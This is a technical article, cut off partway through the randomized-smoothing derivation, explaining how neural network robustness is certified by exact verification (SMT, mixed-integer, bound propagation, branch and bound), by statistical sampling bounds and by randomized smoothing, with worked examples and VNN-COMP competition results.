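# Deductive and statistical certificates of neural network robustness

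## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate is a statement, backed by a specified method, that a neural network's answer always or nearly always stays the same when its input changes within a given limit. Typically, the network is an image classifier and the change is an adjustment of the pixels too slight for a person to notice. Deductive certificates come from a proof about the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and involve no sampling. Statistical certificates depend on random samples and can be false by chance, with a probability that the method keeps below a stated figure.

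### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

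A classifier is robust if small changes to its input don't change its answer. This property can be defined mathematically, and verification researchers have studied it more than any other property of neural networks. Ideally one would prove that the answer is right, but Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that such a proof would need a mathematical definition of the task. Nobody has a mathematical definition of what makes an image a picture of a cat, which is why people use learned networks for the task.

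Robustness to small changes has proved hard to achieve. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was very hard to see, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Networks are still far less robust than human vision, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

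Adversarial examples arise partly because small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by a small amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where its weight is negative, the score rises by ε × m × n. This total grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε, and an image has thousands of inputs. The paper reports that changing each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

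### The perturbation set and the robustness property

A certificate's perturbation set is the set of altered inputs it covers. This is usually all points within a distance r, the radius, of an input x, so the certificate's content depends on the distance measure. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. *SoK*, a survey of certification methods by Li, Xie and Li (2020), illustrates the resulting shapes for a network with only two inputs, where an ℓ2 limit gives a circular perturbation set and an ℓ∞ limit gives a square one.

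A radius means little unless the reader knows which distance it refers to. An ℓ∞ limit allows a small change to every pixel at once, whereas an ℓ2 limit also allows a large change to one pixel if the others barely change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, the most common choice is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255. Changing all 3,072 numbers by that amount produces an image about 1.74 from the original in ℓ2 distance.

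The robustness property can now be written down:

for every x′ within radius r of x, the answer at x′ equals the answer at x.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines the property in this form, which compares the network's answer at x′ with its own answer at x. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, compare the answer at x′ with the correct label instead. The definitions differ when the network is wrong at x. For example, a network that labels an image of a cat, and every nearby image, as a dog satisfies the first definition but not the second. Evaluations account for this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is correct and a certificate exists at a given radius.

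Either way, the property is local, so a certificate for one photograph carries no information about any other. Each input has a largest radius at which the property holds, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius. A certificate at radius r shows that the maximal safe radius is at least r, and an adversarial example at distance d shows that it is less than d.

### What a failed attack leaves open

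Because the property begins with "for every", one counterexample refutes it. An attack is a program that searches for such a counterexample, generally by adjusting the input step by step in the direction that lowers the score of the right answer fastest. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network once on the input it found, but a counterexample may still exist after an attack fails, because the программа may not have searched everywhere. Salvatore and colleagues score networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and note that the share of images that survive is only an upper bound on the true figure, since somebody may later devise a stronger attack. Li and colleagues write that many defences that work against existing attacks fail against an attacker who adapts to them.

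Testing every image in the perturbation set is infeasible. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to eight steps in either direction, the set contains up to 17^3072 different images, a number with 3,780 digits.

Random trials are even worse at finding counterexamples. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an input will rarely hit, and their measurements support this. On a small network for handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the network misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. The weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues considered shows why. Random upward and downward moves mostly cancel, so with 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, a random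 choice of directions typically shifts the score about 55 times less than the worst choice does.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove that a robustness property holds. It has three possible outputs, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 for a proof of robustness, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property. Definitions of completeness usually assume that the verifier has enough time. Neither property is worth much alone, because a verifier could be sound by certifying nothing or complete by certifying everything.

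A robustness certificate requires a sound verifier, but not a complete one. A certificate from a sound verifier establishes that the network is robust at that input, even against attacks that nobody has yet invented. If a sound but incomplete verifier returns no certificate, the network may be fragile there, or the verifier's approximations may be too loose to prove that it is robust.

### What is claimed and how it is established

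A certificate's claim is easily confused with the method used to establish it. The claim may be that no altered input changes the network's answer or that few do, and the method may be deduction or sampling. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of claim by whether they concern the existence of an adversarial example within the radius or the proportion of perturbations that are adversarial. That proportion is the failure rate, the share of randomly drawn altered inputs on which the network's answer changes. A network has probabilistic robustness if its failure rate, under a chosen distribution of perturbations, is below some threshold.

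The vocabulary of the field encourages confusion here. When Li and colleagues write of "probabilistic verification", they mean a method that may certify a fragile input by bad luck, with a probability of at most α. For Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, the same phrase means proving statements about probabilities, and their algorithm computes upper and lower limits on a probability that hold with absolute certainty. In their work chance enters into the property and not into the proof. All four combinations of content and method exist:

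| | By deduction | By sampling |
|---|---|---|
| **No altered input changes the answer** | Exact verification: a proof from the weights that the network's answer is constant over the perturbation set | Randomized smoothing: the answer of the smoothed classifier is constant within a radius, with a stated chance of error |
| **Few altered inputs change the answer** | Branch-and-bound computation of probabilities: the failure rate lies between two limits, with certainty | Monte Carlo estimation: the failure rate is below a limit, with a stated chance of error |

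Zhao rightly puts randomized smoothing with the methods that certify a safe radius, because its claim covers every point within that radius. People misclassify it more often than any other method because it draws random perturbations and so appears to estimate how often they do harm. Its claim applies to a smoothed classifier, which returns whichever answer the original network, or base classifier, gives most often when noise is added to the input. The base classifier may well have adversarial examples inside the certified radius.

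Unlike the top row, the bottom row requires a distribution from which to draw the altered inputs. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) connects the two rows by noting that a failure rate of exactly zero corresponds to a verified network in the classical sense. This is correct when draws are uniform and scores vary continuously, because any point where another class is strictly ahead has a small patch of such points around it. But the patch can be far too small for any practical sample to hit. *RoMA* (2021) treats adversarial inputs as typically so sparse that plain Monte Carlo sampling cannot bound their probability with a feasible number of draws.

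### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with two inputs makes these distinctions concrete. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. Its margin, the score of class A minus the score of class B, is

y = c − relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 − x2)

where relu(z) is the larger of z and 0, and c is a constant. The two ReLU units also appear as the first layer of a worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang. At the centre of the square, where both inputs are 0, the margin is c and the answer is A. The answer changes if y falls below 0. The perturbation set is the whole square, which is the same thing as every point within ℓ∞ distance 1 of the centre.

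With c = 2.5, the network is robust because y is above 0 everywhere on the square. With c = 1.99, it is not robust, because at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 each ReLU unit outputs 1 and y is −0.01. This second network has a negative y on about 0.25% of the square, so some altered inputs change the answer, but fewer than 1% of uniformly drawn inputs do. The 0.25% figure depends on drawing inputs uniformly from the full square. If they were drawn only from the inner square, where x1 and x2 are both between −0.9 and 0.9, the failure rate would be zero.

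### The confidence bound when no sample fails

Suppose someone draws n altered inputs at random, runs the network on each, and sees no change of answer. How high could the failure rate still be? If the true rate is q, all n independent draws pass with probability (1 − q)^n. Let u be the rate at which this probability equals a small number α. Then

(1 − u)^n = α, so u = 1 − α^(1/n).

If the true failure rate were above u, the probability of a clean run would be below α. Someone who declares "the failure rate is at most u" after every clean run, and only then, will therefore be wrong in at most a fraction α of all runs. Statisticians call u the one-sided upper confidence limit at confidence 1 − α. In certification, α is the failure probability of the procedure, while q is the failure rate of the network.

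At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and u is very close to 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The exact formula also works for small samples. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) give the example of seven patients on a drug that can damage hearing. If none of the seven suffers damage, the true rate is below 31% at 90% confidence. They warn against concluding from such a result that a treatment is harmless.

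On the two-input network, a clean run of 300 uniform draws gives a bound of 0.99%. Every run is clean when c = 2.5, and about 47% of runs of that length are clean when c = 1.99. The bound is true even for c = 1.99, where the true rate is 0.25%. A clean run of 300 draws therefore supports the same claim about both networks, although only the one with c = 2.5 is robust. A clean run of 1,200 draws gives a bound of 0.249%, which is false for c = 1.99 because it is just under the true rate. When c = 1.99, such a run occurs 4.9% of the time, within the 5% that the method permits.

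The number of extra samples a better guarantee needs depends on whether one wants higher confidence or a lower bound. Cutting α from 5% to 0.1% raises the bound from about 3/n to about 6.9/n, so keeping the original bound takes 2.3 times as many samples. At a fixed confidence level, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the bound. Getting below 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials with no failures, by the calculation in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), and getting below one in a million takes about three million. If some draws fail, the same reasoning gives a looser bound, roughly 4.7/n at 95% confidence for a single failure.

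Small failure rates are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined how well 520 trials without a failure distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. That result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would be no evidence.

The formula applies only if the draws are independent and come from the distribution named in the claim, and if the tester fixes n in advance. Stopping when the results look good requires a different calculation. Inputs tried by an attack do not meet these conditions because a search program chooses each one based on the last, so even a million failed attempts give no binomial bound on the failure rate.

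## How exact verification proves robustness

Exact verification proves robustness by contradiction. The verifier uses equations and inequalities to describe an altered input that would change the network's answer, then shows that these constraints have no solution.

### Turning the property into constraints

The verifier starts by negating the property, so "every input within the radius gets the same answer" becomes "some input within the radius gets a different answer". In a classifier with ten classes, this means at least one of the nine other scores overtakes the original class's score, and the verifier can check the nine possibilities one at a time. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which research groups run their verifiers on shared problems, follows the same convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition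 (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each problem file describes a counterexample, and that a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description.

Next, the verifier encodes the network. For the two-input network with c = 2.5, a counterexample would have to satisfy all of these conditions:

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- a1 = relu(z1) and a2 = relu(z2)
- y = 2.5 − a1 − a2
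- y < 0

Only the third condition is difficult. The others are linear, and linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, quickly determines whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. A ReLU isn't linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. Its output a equals z when z is at least 0, and equals 0 when z is at most 0. Once the verifier has chosen a piece for each ReLU, the whole problem is linear, and with two ReLUs there are four possible combinations of pieces.

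| Signs | Margin y | Smallest value in this part of the square |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Every point of the square belongs to at least one of these cases, so y is at least 0.5 everywhere and the network is robust. In the first case, for example, a negative y would require x1 to exceed 1.25, but x1 is at most 1. With c = 1.99, y in the first case is 1.99 − 2·x1, which is negative when x1 exceeds 0.995, so the verifier returns a counterexample such as x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

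### Searching the cases

Checking every case is infeasible for larger networks, because n ReLUs can produce up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive states. Even the small, much-studied ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to aircraft, have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations. Practical verifiers therefore try to rule out many combinations at once.

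One approach is satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, which combines a search over logical choices with a solver for arithmetic. Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2017 with Reluplex, a program that extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU. On the two-input network it might start from x1 = x2 = 0, a1 = a2 = 2 and y = −1.5. These values satisfy all the linear conditions, but a1 and a2 should both be 0. Correcting a1 raises y to 0.5, which violates y < 0, so the solver has to adjust other variables. If it keeps having to repair the same ReLU, it splits the problem into that ReLU's two cases, but many ReLUs never need a split.

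NeuralSAT, a more recent verifier from George Mason University, also learns from the cases it rules out. When it finds that no counterexample can have a certain combination of ReLU signs, it adds a logical rule excluding that combination and skips every later case that contains it.

Another approach gives the choice of pieces to a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used this method to evaluate robustness in 2019. Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. A variable δ, which can only be 0 or 1, records which piece applies:

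a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·δ,  a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force a to equal z, and the first then rules out a negative z. If δ is 0, the first and third force a to equal 0, and the second rules out a positive z. The solver minimizes the margin. A positive minimum proves robustness. If the minimum is negative, the solver returns the input that produces it. For the two-input network, l is −2, u is 2 and the minimum margin is 0.5.

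The limits l and u also show which ReLUs need a δ. A ReLU is stable if l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, because it then stays on one piece throughout the perturbation set. Only unstable ReLUs add cases to check, so a large network with few of them can be easier to verify than a small network with many.

### Bounding the margin without splitting

Interval arithmetic finds such limits with the least computation. It computes the smallest and largest value that each unit could take, layer by layer, from the limits of the units before it. In the two-input network, z1 and z2 each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is true but too loose to prove robustness, because it allows both ReLUs to output 2 at once. z1 reaches 2 only where x1 and x2 are both 1, and z2 is 0 there.

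A linear relaxation keeps track of some of these dependencies. It replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines that enclose it:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of a against z, the three lines form a triangle around the ReLU. The mixed-integer encoding yields the same triangle if δ may take any value between 0 and 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1, and substituting it for both ReLUs gives

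y ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5.

This bound improves on −1.5 because writing it in terms of the original inputs makes x2 cancel out. It is still negative, so this attempt fails too.

CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, performs this substitution in deep networks. It works back from the output to the input, replacing each ReLU with one line above it or one line below it. The calculation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to raise the final bound. Adjusting them doesn't help here because both ReLUs are subtracted from the margin, so the bound uses only their upper lines.

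No other convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can improve on the bound of −0.5 for this network, because the triangle is already the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU over its input range. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, it allows both ReLUs to output 1.5, although each actually outputs 1. A tighter bound needs a constraint that links the two units. For instance, a1 + a2 never exceeds 2 on the square, and adding this constraint gives y ≥ 0.5 without any splitting. In a large network, useful constraints are hard to find because there are so many possible groups of units. Semidefinite programming, a more powerful form of convex optimisation, can capture relations between units, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) notes that the heavy computation it requires limits its use on deeper networks.

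### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound, which combines quickly computed bounds with case splitting. The verifier bounds the margin over the whole perturbation set and, if the bound is too low, splits the set and bounds each part separately.

On the two-input network, the first bound is −0.5, so the verifier might split on the sign of z1. Where z1 is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, and relaxing the second gives y ≥ 0.5, which proves the property for this half of the square. Where z1 is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs z1, but relaxing the second still gives a bound of −0.5, at the corner where both inputs are 1. The verifier splits this half again on the sign of z2, and the bound in both parts is 0.5. The proof needs three regions instead of four cases. In a network with 300 unstable ReLUs, proving the property for one region after ten splits rules out 2^290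 combinations of ReLU signs.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Dividing the same square at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5 produces three strips, in which the linear relaxation gives bounds of about 1.17, 0.7 and 0.1. All three are positive, so this is another proof. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five, better than image networks, which have thousands. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

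α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, runs branch and bound on graphics processors. The β refers to its method for using the splits. Inside a region where z1 ≥ 0, back-substitution yields a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin. Minimising this function over the original box is easy but ignores the fact that z1 ≥ 0. The verifier therefore subtracts β·z1 from it, with β at least 0. This can only lower the function inside the region, so the minimum over the box is still a valid bound there, and a suitable β makes that bound higher.

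Other additions reduce the number of regions. Some derive cutting planes, which are extra constraints that involve several neurons. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team also developed a way to discard parts of a region that cannot contain a counterexample. On one class of control problems, this method cut the problem size and the running time by over 50% each.

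### What "unknown" means

A verifier that relies only on interval bounds or a linear relaxation is incomplete, because it must return "unknown" when its bound is negative and it has no counterexample. The two-input network is robust for every c ≥ 2, but interval arithmetic can prove this only for c > 4, and the linear relaxation only for c > 3. The relaxation gives a bound of −0.5 for the robust network with c = 2.5 and −1.01 for the fragile one with c = 1.99, so a negative bound doesn't show whether the network is robust.

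Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. Each split replaces a relaxed ReLU with an exact linear piece, so no approximation remains after finitely many splits. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no linear pieces, so splitting their input range makes the enclosing lines tighter but never exact. Even on a ReLU network, a complete verifier that runs out of time does not determine whether the network is robust.

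SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, is an incomplete verifier. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if none of these settles the problem. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 46%. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but produced only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Simple methods thus find most of the known counterexamples, but most of the proofs require splitting or tighter bounds.

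Evaluations often count "unknown" as a failure, which makes a network look less robust than it may be. Maleki and Adibi call these cases false negatives and measured their effect on a network for handwritten digits. A fast linear-programming verifier certified 14% of the images, and a slower semidefinite one certified 22%. Running the fast verifier first and the slower one on the remaining images certified 36% and took 72 minutes, compared with 156 minutes for the semidefinite verifier alone. The semidefinite method is tighter, so in principle it should have certified every image that the linear-programming one did, but its calculations often failed to converge. The upper limit on robust accuracy for these images was 48%, so 12% remained undecided.

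### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Problems in NP have solutions that a computer can check quickly. This problem is in NP because, given the right linear piece for every ReLU, linear programming can quickly confirm that a counterexample exists. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The standard way to prove this is to translate a known NP-complete problem into the new one.

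The translation starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three variables or their negations. Each variable becomes a network input x between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. Each clause becomes a unit relu(1 − s), where s is the sum of its three terms, counting a variable as x and its negation as 1 − x. When all inputs are 0 or 1, this unit outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Two more units per variable compute relu(x) − relu(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes every clause unit and every such difference 0 is a satisfying assignment, so a verifier that always found such inputs quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

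Therefore, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no complete verifier can run in time polynomial in network size on every network. This worst-case limit doesn't imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify. It also doesn't apply to incomplete verifiers, which can run in polynomial time because they are allowed to return "unknown".

VNN-COMP includes a set of such translated formulas, with up to 100 variables each. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 formulas, while many problems from ordinary image classifiers remained unsolved. The worst-case theorem is therefore a poor guide to which networks are hard to verify. In practice, difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs are unstable and how loose the bounds are.

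The theorem points to a difference in how much evidence the two possible answers need. A counterexample is a single input, however long the search took. A proof of robustness must rule out counterexamples in every region that the verifier created, and nobody knows how to keep such proofs short in general.

### How far verifiers reach

VNN-COMP is the best public measure of how well verifiers scale, because the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost with a time limit for each problem. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track. Kaulen and colleagues rank α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

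The July 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. PyRAT was third with 2,679.

The 94% needs some context, since almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The results of α,β-CROWN on individual benchmarks are more informative:

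| Benchmark | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 aircraft advisory networks, 13,000 parameters each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | Sentence classifiers, 4,000 parameters | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Two image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | One image classifier, 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | Two image classifiers, 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
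| VGG-16 | One image classifier, 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Three networks with binary weights, 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

ACAS Xu shows how much the methods have improved. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN typically needed about two seconds for a proof. On the CIFAR-100 networks, where the limit was 100 seconds, it usually found a counterexample in about one second, while proofs mostly took between 2 and 35 seconds. The pattern was similar on TinyImageNet, where most proofs took under 40 seconds.

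Parameter counts explain little of the difference between the results in the table. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves far fewer ReLUs unstable than a change to the whole image would. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose with straight lines than a ReLU. The benchmark already simplifies them, using few layers and a simpler form of normalisation, and tests a radius of only 1/255.

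A benchmark's success rate also depends on which problems its designers leave out. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so the remaining problems are harder than average. For the vision transformers, they removed both the easy proofs and the images on which an attack succeeded. This left few false properties in the set, so an unsound tool could go unnoticed. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. But ACT also incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. Until someone checks its 200 proofs independently, 123 is the safer figure.

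Some tools in the competition do not always supply a deductive proof. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and may declare a property proved if none of them comes close to violating it. Its developers describe such results as high-confidence but unsound. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes an optional method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Several verifiers together often solve more problems than the best one alone. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a comparison of verification tools, found that leading verifiers complement one another and that none consistently dominates. In the 2026 results, Vibecheck took about four seconds to find a counterexample that α,β-CROWN missed. On each of several other problems, NeuralSAT finished a proof in about 14 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took over a minute.

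In SafeNLP, the competition's one language benchmark, the verifier examines only a small classifier that reads 30 numbers per sentence. It doesn't examine the separate model that first converts sentences into lists of numbers. The proofs cover a box around the numbers for a sentence and its computer-generated rewordings, but they don't show that every rewording a person might think of falls inside the box.

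### Networks trained to be verifiable

How a network was trained affects both whether it is robust and whether the verifier's bounds are tight enough to prove it. Ordinary training rarely produces robustness at the radii that researchers test. Certified training addresses both needs by including a bound on the network's worst-case error, often from interval arithmetic, in the training objective. The resulting weights keep these quickly computed bounds fairly tight.

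The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs while computing exactly the same function, which makes the same property harder to prove. Two equally robust networks can therefore differ greatly in how easily a verifier can certify them.

Many of the larger successes at VNN-COMP involve networks designed with verification in mind. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN's bounds, and one of the two vision transformers had a small interval-bound term in its training objective. These results don't show that verifiers could handle ordinary networks of the same size. The benefit of such training may also depend on the verifier. Maleki and Adibi point out that certified accuracy can drop simply because the verifier computes its bounds differently from the training method.

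Certified training also lowers accuracy. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained networks with state-of-the-art certified methods. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the standard-width network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. At 8/255, the more common radius, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

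Even these networks can be hard to verify. Across six of them, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out. Kaulen selected 60 problems of varying difficulty for the competition, and α,β-CROWN solved 38. Timeouts can obscure which network is more robust. At 2/255, a wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 66.0% for the standard one, but 14.3% of its images timed out, compared with 6.6%. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would have the higher accuracy, 74.6% to 72.6%.

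## How randomized smoothing produces a certificate

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for networks far too large for exact verification, without analysing their weights. It turns the network into a new classifier that outputs the network's most common prediction over noisy copies of the input, and the certificate applies to this new classifier.

### The smoothed classifier

The smoothed classifier g follows from the base classifier f by this formula:

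g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation means that each coordinate of x receives an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Whoever builds the classifier chooses σ in advance and normally uses the same value for every input.

Several groups had tried votes over noisy copies as a defence without proving anything about them. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof, for a method they called PixelDP. They used differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's record can affect the output of a randomised calculation, and applied the same limit to pixels. Bai Li and colleagues then used information theory to prove a larger radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave randomized smoothing its name and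 proved the largest radius that the method's assumptions allow, which is larger than both earlier ones.

The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. A full-size image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, consists of 150,528 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves such an image an ℓ2 distance of about 194, while the certified radii at this noise level are below 2. But the noise is spread over all directions, so in any single direction, including the attacker's, it typically moves the image by only about σ. The radius therefore depends on σ and not on the total length of the noise.

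The proof holds for any base classifier, but the certificate is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy images. A network trained only on clean photographs may not, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images. A newer approach, denoised smoothing, puts a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier f. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, work particularly well as the noise-removing network.

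### From a probability to a radius

Suppose there are two classes and f returns class A with probability at least p on noisy copies of x, where p is above 1/2. If an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, the noise is centred on x + δ instead, so f may return A less often. g still returns A as long as the probability of A remains above 1/2. The proof uses no information about f except p, so it must hold for the worst base classifier consistent with p.

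A two-class classifier divides the input space into a region where it answers A and a region where it doesn't. In the worst case, the A region contains a share p of the noisy copies of x but as few as possible of the noisy copies of x + δ. To find that region, compare how densely the two sets of noisy copies fill the space around each point z. The density around x + δ divided by the density around x is

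exp( (2 δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ² )

Only the term δ·(z − x) depends on z, and it measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The ratio therefore rises steadily in that direction. The worst region contains the points with the lowest ratios, up to a total probability of p. It is therefore a half-space, made up of all points on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

No other region with probability at least p around x keeps less probability than the half-space when the centre moves to x + δ. The argument comes from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who used it in 1933 to find the best test between two statistical hypotheses. Let H be the half-space, k the ratio at its boundary, and S any other such region. Around x, the part of S outside H has at least as much probability as the part of H outside S. The ratio is above k everywhere outside H and at most k inside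 it. Moving the centre to x + δ therefore multiplies the probability of the first part by at least k and the probability of the second by at most k. The rest of S is also in H, so S keeps at least as much probability as H does.

It remains to calculate how much H keeps. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. In the direction of δ, the noise is a one-dimensional bell curve with standard deviation σ. For H to have probability p around x, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The boundary is closer to x + δ by the length of δ, so the probability of A there is at least

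Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is above 1/2 whenever the expression in brackets is positive, which gives the certified radius:

‖δ‖ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For example, if σ is 0.5 and f returns A on 90% of noisy copies, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attack of length 0.5 could reduce the 90% to 61% at worst, so A would still win the vote.

The two-input network from the earlier sections is small enough for p to be calculated exactly. With c = 2.5 and σ = 0.5, the network outputs A for 99.36% of noisy inputs around the centre, which gives a radius of about 1.245. Noise can move inputs outside the square, so they may now lie anywhere in the plane. The nearest point where the base network changes its answer is x1 = 1.25, x2 = 0, at a distance of 1.25. The radius nearly equals this distance because the network's boundary is straight around that point, much like the edge of a half-space.

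### More classes and a limit on the radius

With more than two classes, A only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, B. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of A and pB an upper bound on the probability of every other class. The half-space argument limits how far the probability of A can fall and, in mirror image, how far that of B can rise. The two limits meet at

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

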